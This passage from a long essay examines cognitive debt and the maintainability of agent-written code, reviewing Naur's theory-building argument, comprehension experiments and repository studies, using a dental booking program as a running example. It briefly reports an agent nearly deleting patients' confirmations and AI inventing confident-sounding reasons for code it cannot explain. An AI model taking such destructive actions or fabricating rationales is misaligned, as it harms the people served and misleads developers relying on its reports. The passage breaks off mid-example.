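It's hard to tell how much of this comes from lost knowledge. A state that still runs COBOL probably also has old computers and a small budget, and the tax agency changed its plans several times for reasons unrelated to who understood the code. The tax system is also partly evidence against Naur, because it still processes each year's returns although its original programmers are long gone. He could answer that later staff learned the theory from earlier staff, so the program never died. But his advice to discard old code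 and start afresh looks much too optimistic here. Whoever replaces a tax system has to reproduce what the old one does for every kind of taxpayer, which requires much of the knowledge that a fresh start was supposed to make unnecessary. AI tools that explain or translate old code may make such replacements cheaper.

### How much of Naur's argument holds

Naur's strongest claim, that nobody can revive a program from its documents alone, is either wrong or much less important than it sounds. A new team won't understand the program exactly as the first team did, but it only needs to understand it well enough to make the next change safely. Strangers have learned many open-source projects that well. At Chrome, nearly half of the developers who took over abandoned files had been on the project for less than a year.

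Teams also have more to read than they did in 1985. A repository's full history contains the reasons for many changes, if the programmers wrote them down, as well as the reviewers' objections. Tests can preserve a rule even when nobody remembers it, as an old test did when an agent nearly deleted patients' confirmations. In a commentary on Naur's essay, the software consultant Alistair Cockburn argued that documents need only help the next programmer build a theory, not contain all of it. He thought a few apt comparisons, a statement of each major part's purpose and drawings of how the parts interact would help a new team a great deal.

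Naur's more modest claim, that people who know a program can change it faster and with less damage, fits nearly all of this evidence. How much faster is still unknown, because none of these studies gave the same change to a team that knew the program and to a team that had only its code and documents.

The loss depends heavily on whether anyone who knows the program stays. Most of the people who took over code at Avaya had been there for at least a year, and the developers in Robillard's study got many of their answers from remaining colleagues. The booking company could dismiss three of its five engineers and still have two people to ask about the five-minute wait. If it dismissed all five, the next engineer would have only the code, its history and whatever the old team had written down.

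## What happens to that knowledge when agents write the code

Suppose an agent had built the five-minute wait in the booking program. A dental practice asked for a way to undo cancellations, a developer passed the request on, and the agent made the program hold every message on a list for five minutes. The undo button worked, the tests passed, and the developer approved the change after a quick look. Three months later, all the staff are still at the company, but none of them knows that the list exists.

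An engineer who leaves takes her understanding of the code with her, but the company can ask her to explain it before her last day, call her afterwards, or ask whoever reviewed her code. If an agent wrote the code and nobody worked through it, no person ever understood it, so the company has no one to ask. Authorship records can also hide the problem. If the repository lists the developer who submitted the agent's change as its author, the project may appear to have a truck factor of one when it is actually zero.

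Developers have always used some code they didn't understand, such as libraries and snippets from websites, and no team understands every line of a large system. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding their work requires. By this definition, the booking company has cognitive debt only if someone will have to change how messages go out.

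### Why the understanding never forms

People who write code have to settle every detail, so they come to understand it without setting out to. A reviewer has to work through those details deliberately. For the five-minute wait, the reviewer would have to ask why messages need a delay and what happens to the waiting ones if the program crashes. It's easy to skip these questions when the code looks tidy and the tests pass. Tavantzis and colleagues quote a practitioner who describes looking at a polished AI-assisted pull request and hearing an inner voice whisper, "This seems fine."

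Careful reviewers also run out of time. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests became longer and more numerous. If their typical size is a guide, each developer was adding more than three times as much code a month, but the time available to understand it hadn't grown.

The agent's own reasons usually disappear too. For example, it may have considered adding an "Are you sure?" box and decided against it. Unless someone saves the log or the agent writes down its reason, the next session starts without it. Another practitioner in the same review says the knowledge in a finished session leaves "no forwarding address", whereas some of a departing colleague's understanding survives in notes, chats and memory.

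### A student team and three kinds of debt

The term "cognitive debt" spread among programmers after February 2026, when the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey wrote about an entrepreneurship course she had taught. Student teams were building software products and adding features quickly. By week seven or eight, one team could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code and hurried shortcuts. When Storey talked to them, she found nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together.

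Storey's example is a good illustration but weak evidence. Storey describes one team, doesn't say how much of its code AI had written, and acknowledges that the code may also have been messy. Before AI, student projects also fell apart in week eight.

In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) turned the idea into a model with three kinds of debt. Technical debt is in the code and makes it hard to change. Cognitive debt is in people, who can't reason safely about changes because the team's shared understanding has worn away. Intent debt is in documents, tests and specifications that leave out the goals, limits and reasons people and agents need to know what the system is for.

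In Storey's model, each kind of debt can lead to more of the others, as in the booking program. The program has intent debt because nobody recorded that the wait exists because receptionists undo mistakes within a minute or two. A new engineer therefore doesn't know why the wait is there, which is cognitive debt. She sends cancellation notices without using the list, which adds technical debt because the program now has two ways of sending messages. This makes the code even harder for the next engineer to understand.

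Storey expects AI to reduce technical debt, since agents can tidy code and write tests, but to increase the other two kinds. A codebase could then score better on every usual measure of code quality while its team understands it less.

Some readers replied that this is poor engineering, and that clear specifications and rigorous reviews would prevent it. Storey agreed in principle but said incentives have changed, because adding code has become so easy that even disciplined teams have to hold themselves back. Both can be right, since a team can avoid the debt by slowing down but then gives up some of the speed that made agents attractive.

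In April 2026 the consultancy Thoughtworks listed the problem under "Caution" in its Technology Radar, a regular guide to tools and techniques. Its entry, *Codebase cognitive debt* (2026), describes a loop in which weaker understanding also makes developers worse at guiding agents. According to the entry, a team that doesn't address this reaches a point where small changes cause unexpected failures and attempts to clean up the code make it riskier. The entry gives no data, and it isn't fully independent of Storey, who had discussed the subject at a retreat that Thoughtworks organised in February.

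### Experiments on people who code with AI

The best-known experiment is a randomised trial from Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). It involved 52 developers learning Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once that none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that had access to their code and could write the whole solution. The other half worked without AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs and then took a quiz without AI. They knew about the quiz but were told to work as fast as possible.

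The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the other group averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, which is a large part of maintenance. The people without AI may have done better on these questions because they had run into more errors and fixed them on their own.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

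| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
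| Had it find and fix their errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, about the same as the group without AI, and the twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. This suggests that AI harms learning only when people use it in place of thinking, but the trial can't confirm that because it randomly assigned access to AI, not ways of using it. Anthropic doesn't claim that the patterns caused the difference, and people who ask about concepts may be better learners to begin with. The 86% also comes from only two people.

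The quiz tested knowledge of a library, not of one's own program. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half had an agent that edited their files, and half had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The students then answered questions about their own code, mostly from memory. Agent users built better pages in less time but scored much lower on the questions.

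Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features such as a reset button, with help only from the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well, because the agent users understood their code less but started from better code. So good code can make up for weak understanding, at least on a small program an hour later.

In the same experiment, agent users who reviewed and accepted changes file by file scored 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. The careful reviewers also knew more about web programming beforehand. Even so, they scored below the average for students who had written the code with the chatbot.

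*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) provides the most useful comparison for the question of what happens when the programmers who wrote the code have left. Its 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, wrote one small Java program by hand and another with a chatbot. The researchers then asked them, without warning, to find errors planted in both programs and in a third they had never seen.

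| | Wrote it by hand | Wrote it with a chatbot | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time on the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per error | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

The last column is a rough stand-in for code whose author has left, though that program contained five errors and the others contained four. People who had used the chatbot knew the code less well than an author but much better than a stranger. Those who relied most on the AI's code and copied most from the task description into their prompts did worse than other chatbot users. One participant said they considered the generated code checked once the tests passed.

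Not every study finds a clear loss. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in understanding between people who used AI and people who didn't. In *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026), ten experienced developers used an agent on an unfamiliar program. For eight of them, passing the tests and being able to explain the solution went together. One passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution.

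These experiments were all small and used AI models that are now several releases old. Better models could widen the gap, because developers would have fewer mistakes to correct and so less reason to look at the code. Oertel and colleagues point out that better models could also narrow it by writing code closer to what developers expect. Shen and Tamkin think agents probably weaken learning more than the chat assistant they tested did, because developers using agents need to think less about what to ask.

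### Evidence about teams

The experiments tested individuals in sessions of an hour or two. The evidence for the larger claim, that teams gradually lose the ability to change their own software, is testimony. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, published between February 2025 and September 2026. One describes a ten-minute fix becoming "a four-hour forensic investigation" when no one understands the system. In others, the writers say they hesitate to touch parts of a program they no longer trust.

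The review doesn't estimate how common such experiences are. Many of the articles respond to Storey's post, and Storey is one of the review's authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) summarises a study of 621 diaries by 207 students, which had more mixed results. Some students accepted code without understanding it, while others used AI to understand their code better. The paper concludes that the amount of AI use is a poor guide to the amount of debt.

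*Epistemological Debt* (2026) proposes a test of the larger claim. Among otherwise similar organisations, those that rely more on AI should take longer to diagnose unfamiliar failures, and measured differences in understanding should account for the delay. The claim fails if heavy users of AI understand their systems as well as others do, or diagnose failures just as fast. Nobody has run this test. In the closest evidence, from the company where a third of changes went in without human review, He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers had to undo.

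### Directing agents with a coarser theory

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, accepts Naur's view of programming but argues that programmers can use agents and still keep their theory of the program. He typically runs two or three agents at once and checks each result against his own understanding of the system. About 80% of the results don't fit, and he stops or corrects the agents that produced them. He examines the rest carefully, and about half of that ends up in a pull request. Rejecting nine tenths of the output would be hard without a theory to judge it by.

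Goedecke admits that his theory of the code is less detailed than when he wrote every line, but argues that every programmer's theory leaves something out. People who know their own code thoroughly often know little about the operating system under it or the machine instructions it compiles to.

The comparison with operating systems is weak because other people understand operating systems, whereas perhaps nobody knows the details that Goedecke skips in a part an agent wrote. He is also unusually strict. In the SWE-chat logs, developers kept 44% of the agents' code, roughly four times his share, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. And he may have learned some of his systems before agents wrote much of them, which a new employee couldn't have done.

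How much harm a less detailed theory does depends on what it leaves out. An engineer can safely forget how the booking program sorts its list of messages, because the code shows it. But receptionists often undo cancellations, and nobody can work that out from the code. A developer who knew only that one part of the program sends all messages, and why, would have avoided texting forty patients by mistake.

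### Whether agents can hold a theory

If agents could hold the theory themselves, it would matter less whether people did. Goedecke thinks agents can build one, at least for ordinary kinds of software. Their logs show them guessing how a system works, testing the guess and revising it, and when he and an agent look for the same bug, the agent sometimes finds it first. He doesn't much care whether this counts as a "real" theory if it gives correct answers.

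Evidence from inside the models partly supports him. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) found that simple statistical tools could use a model's internal activity to recover properties of the program an agent was editing, and even of later versions it hadn't written yet. So the model keeps some representation of the program and updates it as the code changes.

Agents' understanding of code has limits, though. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel, 2026) tested agents on 6,840 artificial coding tasks of increasing size. Agents were nearly perfect on most of them, however large, because they could write scripts to search and edit the code. But when they had to merge the shared logic of two similar pieces of code while preserving every difference, their accuracy fell as the code grew. They relied too much on names and had trouble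 with differences of a single line, and the rule about eight in the morning could easily be a single line. The study used models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so current agents may do better.

Goedecke thinks the bigger problem is that agents can't keep a theory they have built. Each session starts from nothing, so agents are always in the position of Naur's new team. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) argues that if a theory exists mainly in programmers' heads, as Naur believed, a model can't learn it and the programmer has to hold all of it. The paper rejects that premise and argues that well-written prose can convey a theory. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) disagrees with Naur more strongly, arguing that the theory has to be outside anyone's mind, mostly in the code, because a machine can run and check it there.

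Code is a good record of what a program does, and tests can record what it must keep doing, but neither shows which alternatives the team rejected. If the team once tried an "Are you sure?" box and dropped it, an agent may well propose the box again.

Still, an agent is available at any hour and can read the whole repository in minutes. One of Robillard's interviewees described a days-long search for a problem, which a good agent could probably have shortened greatly. Studies of staff turnover from before 2025 may therefore overstate the harm done by losing people today, at least for questions about what the code does and where.

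Agents have a harder time explaining why code was written a certain way, because they can only guess if nobody recorded the reason. A practitioner quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues complains that AI will "invent a confident-sounding reason". Storey warns that generated explanations can make a team seem to understand its code when it doesn't. But the two developers in Shen and Tamkin's trial who questioned the assistant after it wrote their code scored highest, so asking can help people who try to learn from the answers.

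### When the debt is worth taking on

Storey presents cognitive debt mainly as a risk, but she also discusses treating it as a strategy. She thinks her students were right to want quick feedback on their ideas. Some practitioners go further and say that people often don't need to understand the code. They compare this to managers, who have always had to trust their staff.

A rough rule is that the debt pays off when

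*s* > *n* × *c*,

where *s* is the time an agent saves in writing the code, *n* is the number of later changes and *c* is the extra time each change takes because nobody understands the code. If an agent saves ten hours and poor understanding adds three hours to each change, the debt is worth it for up to three changes. The extra time should shrink as engineers learn the code by changing it. A prototype that the team throws away never has to repay anything, whereas the booking program may need changes for ten years.

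In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, using a chatbot cut the average programming time from 24 minutes 41 seconds to 14 minutes 31 seconds, but searching the code for errors afterwards took 30 seconds longer. It would take about twenty such searches to use up the time saved. However, the programs were tiny, and participants had seen them earlier in the same session. Those who had used the chatbot also missed more errors, and this comparison of times leaves out the damage that a missed error can do.

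A firm can't manage cognitive debt well if it doesn't know how much it has. Many practitioners say this debt is invisible until something breaks, and Storey cites research in which people who accepted AI's answers uncritically became more confident even when the answers were wrong. But in programming experiments by Oertel and by Balepur and Baumler, people who said they understood their code less also tended to do worse when tested. Asking developers which parts of a system they can explain may therefore be an inexpensive way for a firm to find some of its debt.

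Rebuilding an understanding of the code requires engineers with time to read and work on it. The booking company could lose that understanding while it still had five engineers, then dismiss the people who would have rebuilt it. New engineers could still recover much of it from the code, with an agent's help. Intent debt is harder to fix because, as Storey notes, reasons that nobody recorded at the time are sometimes impossible to recover.

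## How well agent-written code holds up under later changes

When a firm lets agents write its code, losing the knowledge behind a program matters less if the code is easy to change without that knowledge. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups measured how easy agent-written code is to change. Their results conflict, partly because they measured maintainability in different ways.

### Three ways to measure maintainability

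Researchers can compute a score from the code itself. The best-known score, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a function. It equals one plus the number of points where the code branches. In the booking program, a function that only sends a reminder has a complexity of 1. If it first checks for a landline, for a child and for the time of day, its complexity is 4. Other scores count lines, copied passages, or warnings from static analysis tools, which search code for known bad patterns without running it. These scores are easy enough to compute for thousands of projects, but they don't measure whether the code does what it is meant to do. The engineer who made cancellation notices skip the five-minute list probably improved the program's scores, because sending a text directly takes less code than putting it on a list.

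Another method is to follow code through its project's history and record who changes it, how soon and why. This captures real maintenance, but the changes are hard to interpret. People may keep changing a feature because it is broken or because customers like it and want more. They may leave a file alone because it works, because nobody uses it, or because they are afraid to change it.

The most direct way to test how well code holds up under later changes is to give a person or an agent a follow-up task and see whether they succeed and how long they take. But the task has to be small enough for an experiment, and the result depends on who gets it. Code that is hard for an agent to work with may be clear to a person, or the reverse.

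### The same task on human and agent code

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) used follow-up tasks in a method they call CodeThread. They started with benchmark tasks from real software projects. Each task has a written request, the project's code at the time, and tests of whether a change meets the request.

The researchers first removed the code inside the functions that the task concerned, leaving only the functions' names and inputs, and had an agent write new code from a description. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the tests of existing behaviour and still failed the tests for the requested change. This produced two versions of the program with the same test results, one written by the original developers and one written partly by an agent. An agent then attempted the requested change on each version.

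The 1,377 tasks came from 78 projects in ten programming languages. The main comparison covers the 406 tasks on which the code from all four models met the conditions. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when a model built on agent code instead of human code. The last row combines the others.

| Follow-up task | Number | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 | Average |
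|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | 210 | −7.6 | +0.5 | −3.8 | −5.2 | −4.0 |
| Adding a feature | 104 | −2.9 | −2.9 | −15.4 | −3.8 | −6.3 |
| Refactoring | 70 | −7.1 | +2.9 | −15.7 | −12.9 | −8.2 |
| Feature and refactoring | 22 | −4.5 | 0 | −18.2 | −4.5 | −6.8 |
| All | 406 | −6.2 | 0 | −9.6 | −6.2 | −5.5 |

On average, the models succeeded on 51% of tasks when changing human-written code and 46% when changing agent-written code. Among the larger groups of tasks, the success rate fell most for refactoring. The biggest drop on any one benchmark was 13.1 points, when GLM 4.7 fell from 45.2% to 32.0% on a set of large changes to professional codebases.

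GPT-5 is the main exception, since it solved 187 of the 406 tasks with human code and the same number with agent code. Patel and colleagues suspect its score had less room to drop because it did worse than the other models on human code. On one benchmark, Claude scored 6.2 points higher with agent code, but the comparison covered only 16 tasks, so the difference is a single task.

Each model tried each task only once, so luck played a part. In 454 cases, a model succeeded with one version and failed with the other. The human version was the one that worked in 64% of these cases, which is too large a share to attribute to chance, but the reverse happened in the other 162.

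### Errors that never arrive

Patel and colleagues then looked for properties of the code that predicted which version would work. Complexity and other standard metrics for the agent's first version predicted almost nothing. When the agent had changed how a function handles bad input or errors, the odds that only the human version would work were 1.83 times as high. These odds also rose when the model made a larger edit to the agent version than to the human one, and when the task was easier.

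Suppose the booking program has a function that looks up a patient's mobile number. If there is no number on file, the developers' version stops with an error and the agent's version returns a blank. Both pass the tests, which only use patients who have numbers. The practices later ask for the program to email anyone without a mobile number, and whoever makes the change writes code that sends the email when the error occurs. In the agent's version the error never occurs, so those patients get neither a text nor an email.

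This accounts for only part of the gap. The researchers had a language model examine failures on agent code that contained such a difference, and in about a fifth of those failures it could connect the difference to the failing test. The researchers haven't isolated the cause of most of the others.

The comparison may also favour human code for reasons unrelated to quality. The follow-up tests come from projects built around the developers' version, so a test may expect the exact error that the developers chose to raise. Such failures would still be real, because the rest of a real program also relies on unwritten conventions like these. A more serious worry is that the models may have seen the developers' code, or even their solution to the follow-up task, in training, because the benchmarks use public projects.

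The models date from the second half of 2025 and early 2026, and each task had only one follow-up step.

### Agents that keep extending their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested longer sequences of changes. An agent builds a small program from a description and then extends it over several steps, 196 in total across 36 problems. At each step the agent starts a new session with only the existing code and a new description, much like Naur's group B without any help from group A. The agent cannot see the tests, and it chooses the program's internal structure.

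One problem asks for a tool that searches code, at first only in Python files. The second step adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent can add a language easily if it kept the Python-specific code separate, but has to rewrite much of the program if that code is spread throughout it.

The benchmark computes two scores after every step. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate others or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how much of the program's complexity sits in functions that are already too complex. Each function *f* gets a mass,

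mass(*f*) = complexity(*f*) × √lines(*f*),

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. If a program has one function with 16 lines and a complexity of 4, and another with 100 lines and a complexity of 12, their masses are 16 and 120, and erosion is 120/136, or 88%.

Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 by adding nearly identical code for each new option. The average cost per step more than doubled between the first step and the last.

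Erosion also rose over time in 53% of 473 human-written open-source Python projects, but more slowly than in the agents' programs, and its average level was half as high. The comparison is loose because the human projects were already established, while the agents built small programs from scratch to meet changing requirements.

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page, which lists 34 runs, has results for newer models. The strict success rate in the table is the share of steps at which a program passed every test for that step and all earlier ones. The core rate counts only the main tests for the current step.

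| Model and effort setting | Strict success | Core success | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Average of the 473 human projects | | | 0.34 | 0.19 |

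The newer models write less redundant code, and GPT-6 Astra at its higher setting writes less of it than the human average. The page lists more wasteful patterns than the paper used, so the human figures are only a rough guide. Erosion has hardly improved, and the strict success rate has risen by only 1.5 points. The page doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2, which made the large jump on the Remote Labor Index.

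The strict rate is a harsh measure, because if the agent gets a rare case wrong at the second step, the program can fail at every later step. A customer might be happy with a program that passes the main tests about 70% of the time and gets repairs in between. But repeatedly extending a program is clearly much harder for agents than the self-contained jobs they now do well.

### Whether tidier code is easier to extend

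Orlanski and colleagues also told some agents to avoid wasteful and overcomplicated code. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but its strict success rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Its code started out better but usually still got worse from step to step.

The tidier programs did no better at the later steps, which is evidence against the idea that erosion makes programs harder for agents to extend. The extra instructions may have distracted the model from getting the program right, hiding some of the benefit of tidier code. But the 2026 paper *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* found much the same in a more controlled test, where agents finished 33 tasks equally often with clean and messy versions of the same code. Clean code still had an advantage, because agents left a smaller footprint when working on it.

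Together with the CodeThread results, this suggests that complexity scores are a poor guide to whether an agent will make the next change successfully. They may be a better guide to what the change will cost or how well people will handle it.

### Flaws that stay in the code

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran static analysis on code from 6,299 GitHub projects, just before and just after each of about 302,600 commits carrying an AI tool's signature. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one flaw, for a total of 484,366 flaws.

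Nearly nine in ten of the issues were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't break it. The most common was code that catches every error, whatever its cause. In one example, the code ignored any failure to load a file and carried on. The same kind of habit predicted trouble in CodeThread.

Of the flaws that the researchers could track, 22.7% remained in the latest version of the project. The share was 21.3% for flaws less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. If these groups are comparable, developers either remove a flaw fairly soon or leave it for good. Some flaws disappear without anyone noticing them when someone deletes or rewrites the surrounding code.

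AI commits also removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added about one and a half times as many security flaws as they removed. Liu and colleagues had no matching figures for human commits, so their study can't show whether AI code is worse than human code. It does show that a firm shouldn't count on later work to clean up everything agents leave behind. The counts include false alarms, which made up about one in seven of the flaws the researchers checked by hand.

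### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied whole projects before and after they adopted Cursor. It compared 806 GitHub projects containing Cursor's configuration files with 1,380 similar projects without them. Most of the adopters started between August 2024 and March 2025.

In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and these increases lasted. A further analysis, which related each project's code quality to its later speed, suggested that the extra warnings and complexity slowed the work down.

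The Cursor study is the best evidence that poor scores have real consequences, but it seems to conflict with CodeThread, where the same kind of score predicted almost nothing. The studies differ in scale, though. CodeThread compared small passages that did the same job, while the Cursor projects grew more complex as a whole over months, and people had to find their way around them.

Part of the slowdown may have occurred because developers installed the tool at the start of a burst of work that would have ended anyway. The researchers matched projects on their activity over the previous six months, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. Half the adopting projects had three contributors or fewer, so the results may not apply to large firms. Newer models may also produce code with fewer problems.

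### How often people change agent-written files

Studies of project histories are more favorable to agents. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects. In the first month, the agent-created files received about half as many commits as the human-created files. The gap narrowed from the fourth month.

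Bug fixes made up 12% of commits to the agent-written files and 17% of commits to the human-written ones. The most common change to an agent-written file was a new feature. Sawada and colleagues mention that developers may have avoided files they found hard to understand, or that some of the files may not have been in use.

People made 83% of the commits to the agent-written files, which suggests that firms would be taking a risk if they dismissed their engineers once agents had written the code. The figure is weaker evidence about what agents can do, because it reflects how people divided the work in 2025 and early 2026. Developers who fixed a file by hand may never have asked an agent to try.

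Other studies of project histories reach different verdicts:

| Study | What it followed | Result for agent-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan (2026), *Not All Agents Are Equal* | 26,283 pull requests for 90 days | No more follow-up commits per changed line than for human code |
| Xia and Miller (2026), *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* | Lines added to 182 projects over a year | Changed about as often as human code, but corrected 46% more often |
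| *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) | Commits for 30 and 90 days | More follow-up activity, from more people |

Kraishan also found large differences between agents. Somebody undid a change in the most heavily edited file within 90 days for 6.1% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those from Devin, an agent that carries out whole tasks alone. The figure for human pull requests was 11.5%. Some of the gap between the agents may exist because people gave Codex easier jobs.

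In Xia and Miller's data, an additional ten percentage points in the share of changes a project merged without review was associated with about 6% more maintenance on agent code. The company that stopped having people review a third of its changes saw no such harm, but it tracked each change for only a few weeks.

### What happens when researchers count differently

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, asked whether such studies disagree about how well agents' code lasts or about how to measure it. They analysed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests using 88 defensible methods.

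Their main measure is a hazard ratio, which is the chance that a still-unchanged agent-written line will be changed at a given moment, divided by the same chance for a human-written line. A ratio below 1 means agent-written lines last longer. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, the ratio was below 1 in 42 of 44 analyses, and the difference was statistically significant in 24 of the 44. For Devin, the difference was not significant in 40 of 44 analyses.

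Counting folders of code that came from elsewhere or that a tool had generated can change how agents compare with human programmers. These folders held about a third of the human-written lines but under 4% of the agents' lines, and projects often replace them in one go. When they were counted, the share of human-written lines that someone later changed was 50% instead of 30%, which made the agents look far better.

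The reasons for changes are also hard to determine. A keyword search of commit messages found that developers changed Devin's code for different reasons than human-written code. Three language models, whose labels agreed much better with human labels, found no such difference. After correcting for the models' errors, the researchers estimated that about one change in four fixed a defect, whether an agent or a person had written the code.

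This weakens Xia and Miller's finding about corrections but doesn't refute it. They sorted changes with a more carefully designed program, whose results closely matched a hand-checked sample, and their data run into 2026. When Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data, the result depended on how they sorted the commits.

One finding held under every way of counting. People made most of the changes to agent-written code, 87.7% in the main analysis.

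### When people extend AI-assisted code

Unlike these studies, *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) gave people the same follow-up task on two kinds of code. The trial had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, they added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The median time was about 31% shorter with the assistant.

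In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned these solutions to new participants, who extended them without AI. The new developers took about as long and produced code of about the same quality whether or not an assistant had helped with the first version. The quality score came from CodeScene, the company where Borg works. A further analysis suggested that any advantage of the AI-assisted code was small.

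The trial took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Even with an AI assistant, the first developer usually still had to work through the code before handing it on. The result is reassuring about code written that way, but it is weak evidence about code that nobody read.

The experiment in which students built a web page with an agent comes closer, and it also found no clear disadvantage on a follow-up task. But those students extended their own small programs within the same session, rather than code someone else had left them.

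### Why the studies disagree

Agent-written code held up badly in CodeThread and SlopCodeBench, where agents made the later changes, but not in the experiments by Borg and with the students, where people made them. People may cope better with agent-written code than agents do. The code may also have been different, because Borg's participants had written much of it themselves.

Code in a real project has also usually passed through a person who could reject it, whereas the two benchmarks had no such review. Developers in the SWE-chat logs committed less than half of what agents wrote. A firm that keeps its reviewers should probably expect results more like those from real projects, while one that lets agents build on agent-written code without review is closer to the benchmark conditions.

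The answer to who maintains agent-written code depends partly on how long a study follows it. Rahman and colleagues describe a study in which the same agent made most of the follow-up fixes to its own pull requests, but it covered only verified fixes in the first 30 days. When Devin changed its own code, it typically did so within three days of the merge. In a sample of 20 such changes, 14 continued the original job or a series of similar jobs. Over longer periods and across all kinds of changes, people did most of the maintenance.

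A short study can also miss problems that appear later. A one-month study of the Cursor projects would have found a very large gain in speed. Sawada and colleagues would have found a bigger advantage for agent-written files if they had stopped after the first month.

Tracking code for longer creates a different problem, because the models change in the meantime. In an earlier analysis by Rahman's group, Devin's code lasted about as long as human code overall, but the part merged after mid-May 2025 lasted longer. Devin may have improved, or people may have given it different tasks. By the time researchers have followed an agent's code for two years, firms will have moved on to other agents.

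### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet spent years following people who maintain agent-written systems. In a good test, researchers would have agents and engineers build several programs to the same specifications, then give each program to a team that had no part in writing it. The teams would receive the same change requests for three years, and the researchers would compare the time each change took and the faults it caused. Some teams could use agents and others not, to separate the effect of who wrote the code from the effect of maintaining it with agents.

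Such an experiment would be expensive, and coding agents came into wide use only in 2025. A firm could get some evidence for less money by recording who or what wrote each part of its code and how long later changes to that part take.

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and hypotheses of a planned study that has no results yet. The researchers will draw on a pool of about 628,000 past issues from mature open-source projects, using fixes that developers made before 2021 so that AI can't have written them. For each issue, they plan to restore the project to its state before the fix, have agents solve the same issue, and compare the two solutions. They will also test whether technical debt builds up faster across releases when agents do the work, as they expect.

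The study will have the human comparison that Liu and colleagues lacked. However, it will measure technical debt mostly with scores computed from the code, which were weak predictors of success in CodeThread. It will also use models from early 2026, and nobody will have to change the agents' fixes afterwards.

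## Documents, tests, proofs and rewrites in place of the original authors

Suppose the booking company has dismissed all five engineers and hired a new one to change how the program sends messages. Even if the code is easy to edit, she needs to know what the program does now, why it works that way and which changes are safe. The old team could have told her. Instead she has whatever they wrote down, their tests and a coding agent, and she could also propose rewriting the program.

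### Decision records

An architecture decision record is a short note about one design choice, which the team keeps in the repository beside the code. It usually describes the problem, the choice and its consequences. A record for the five-minute wait might read:

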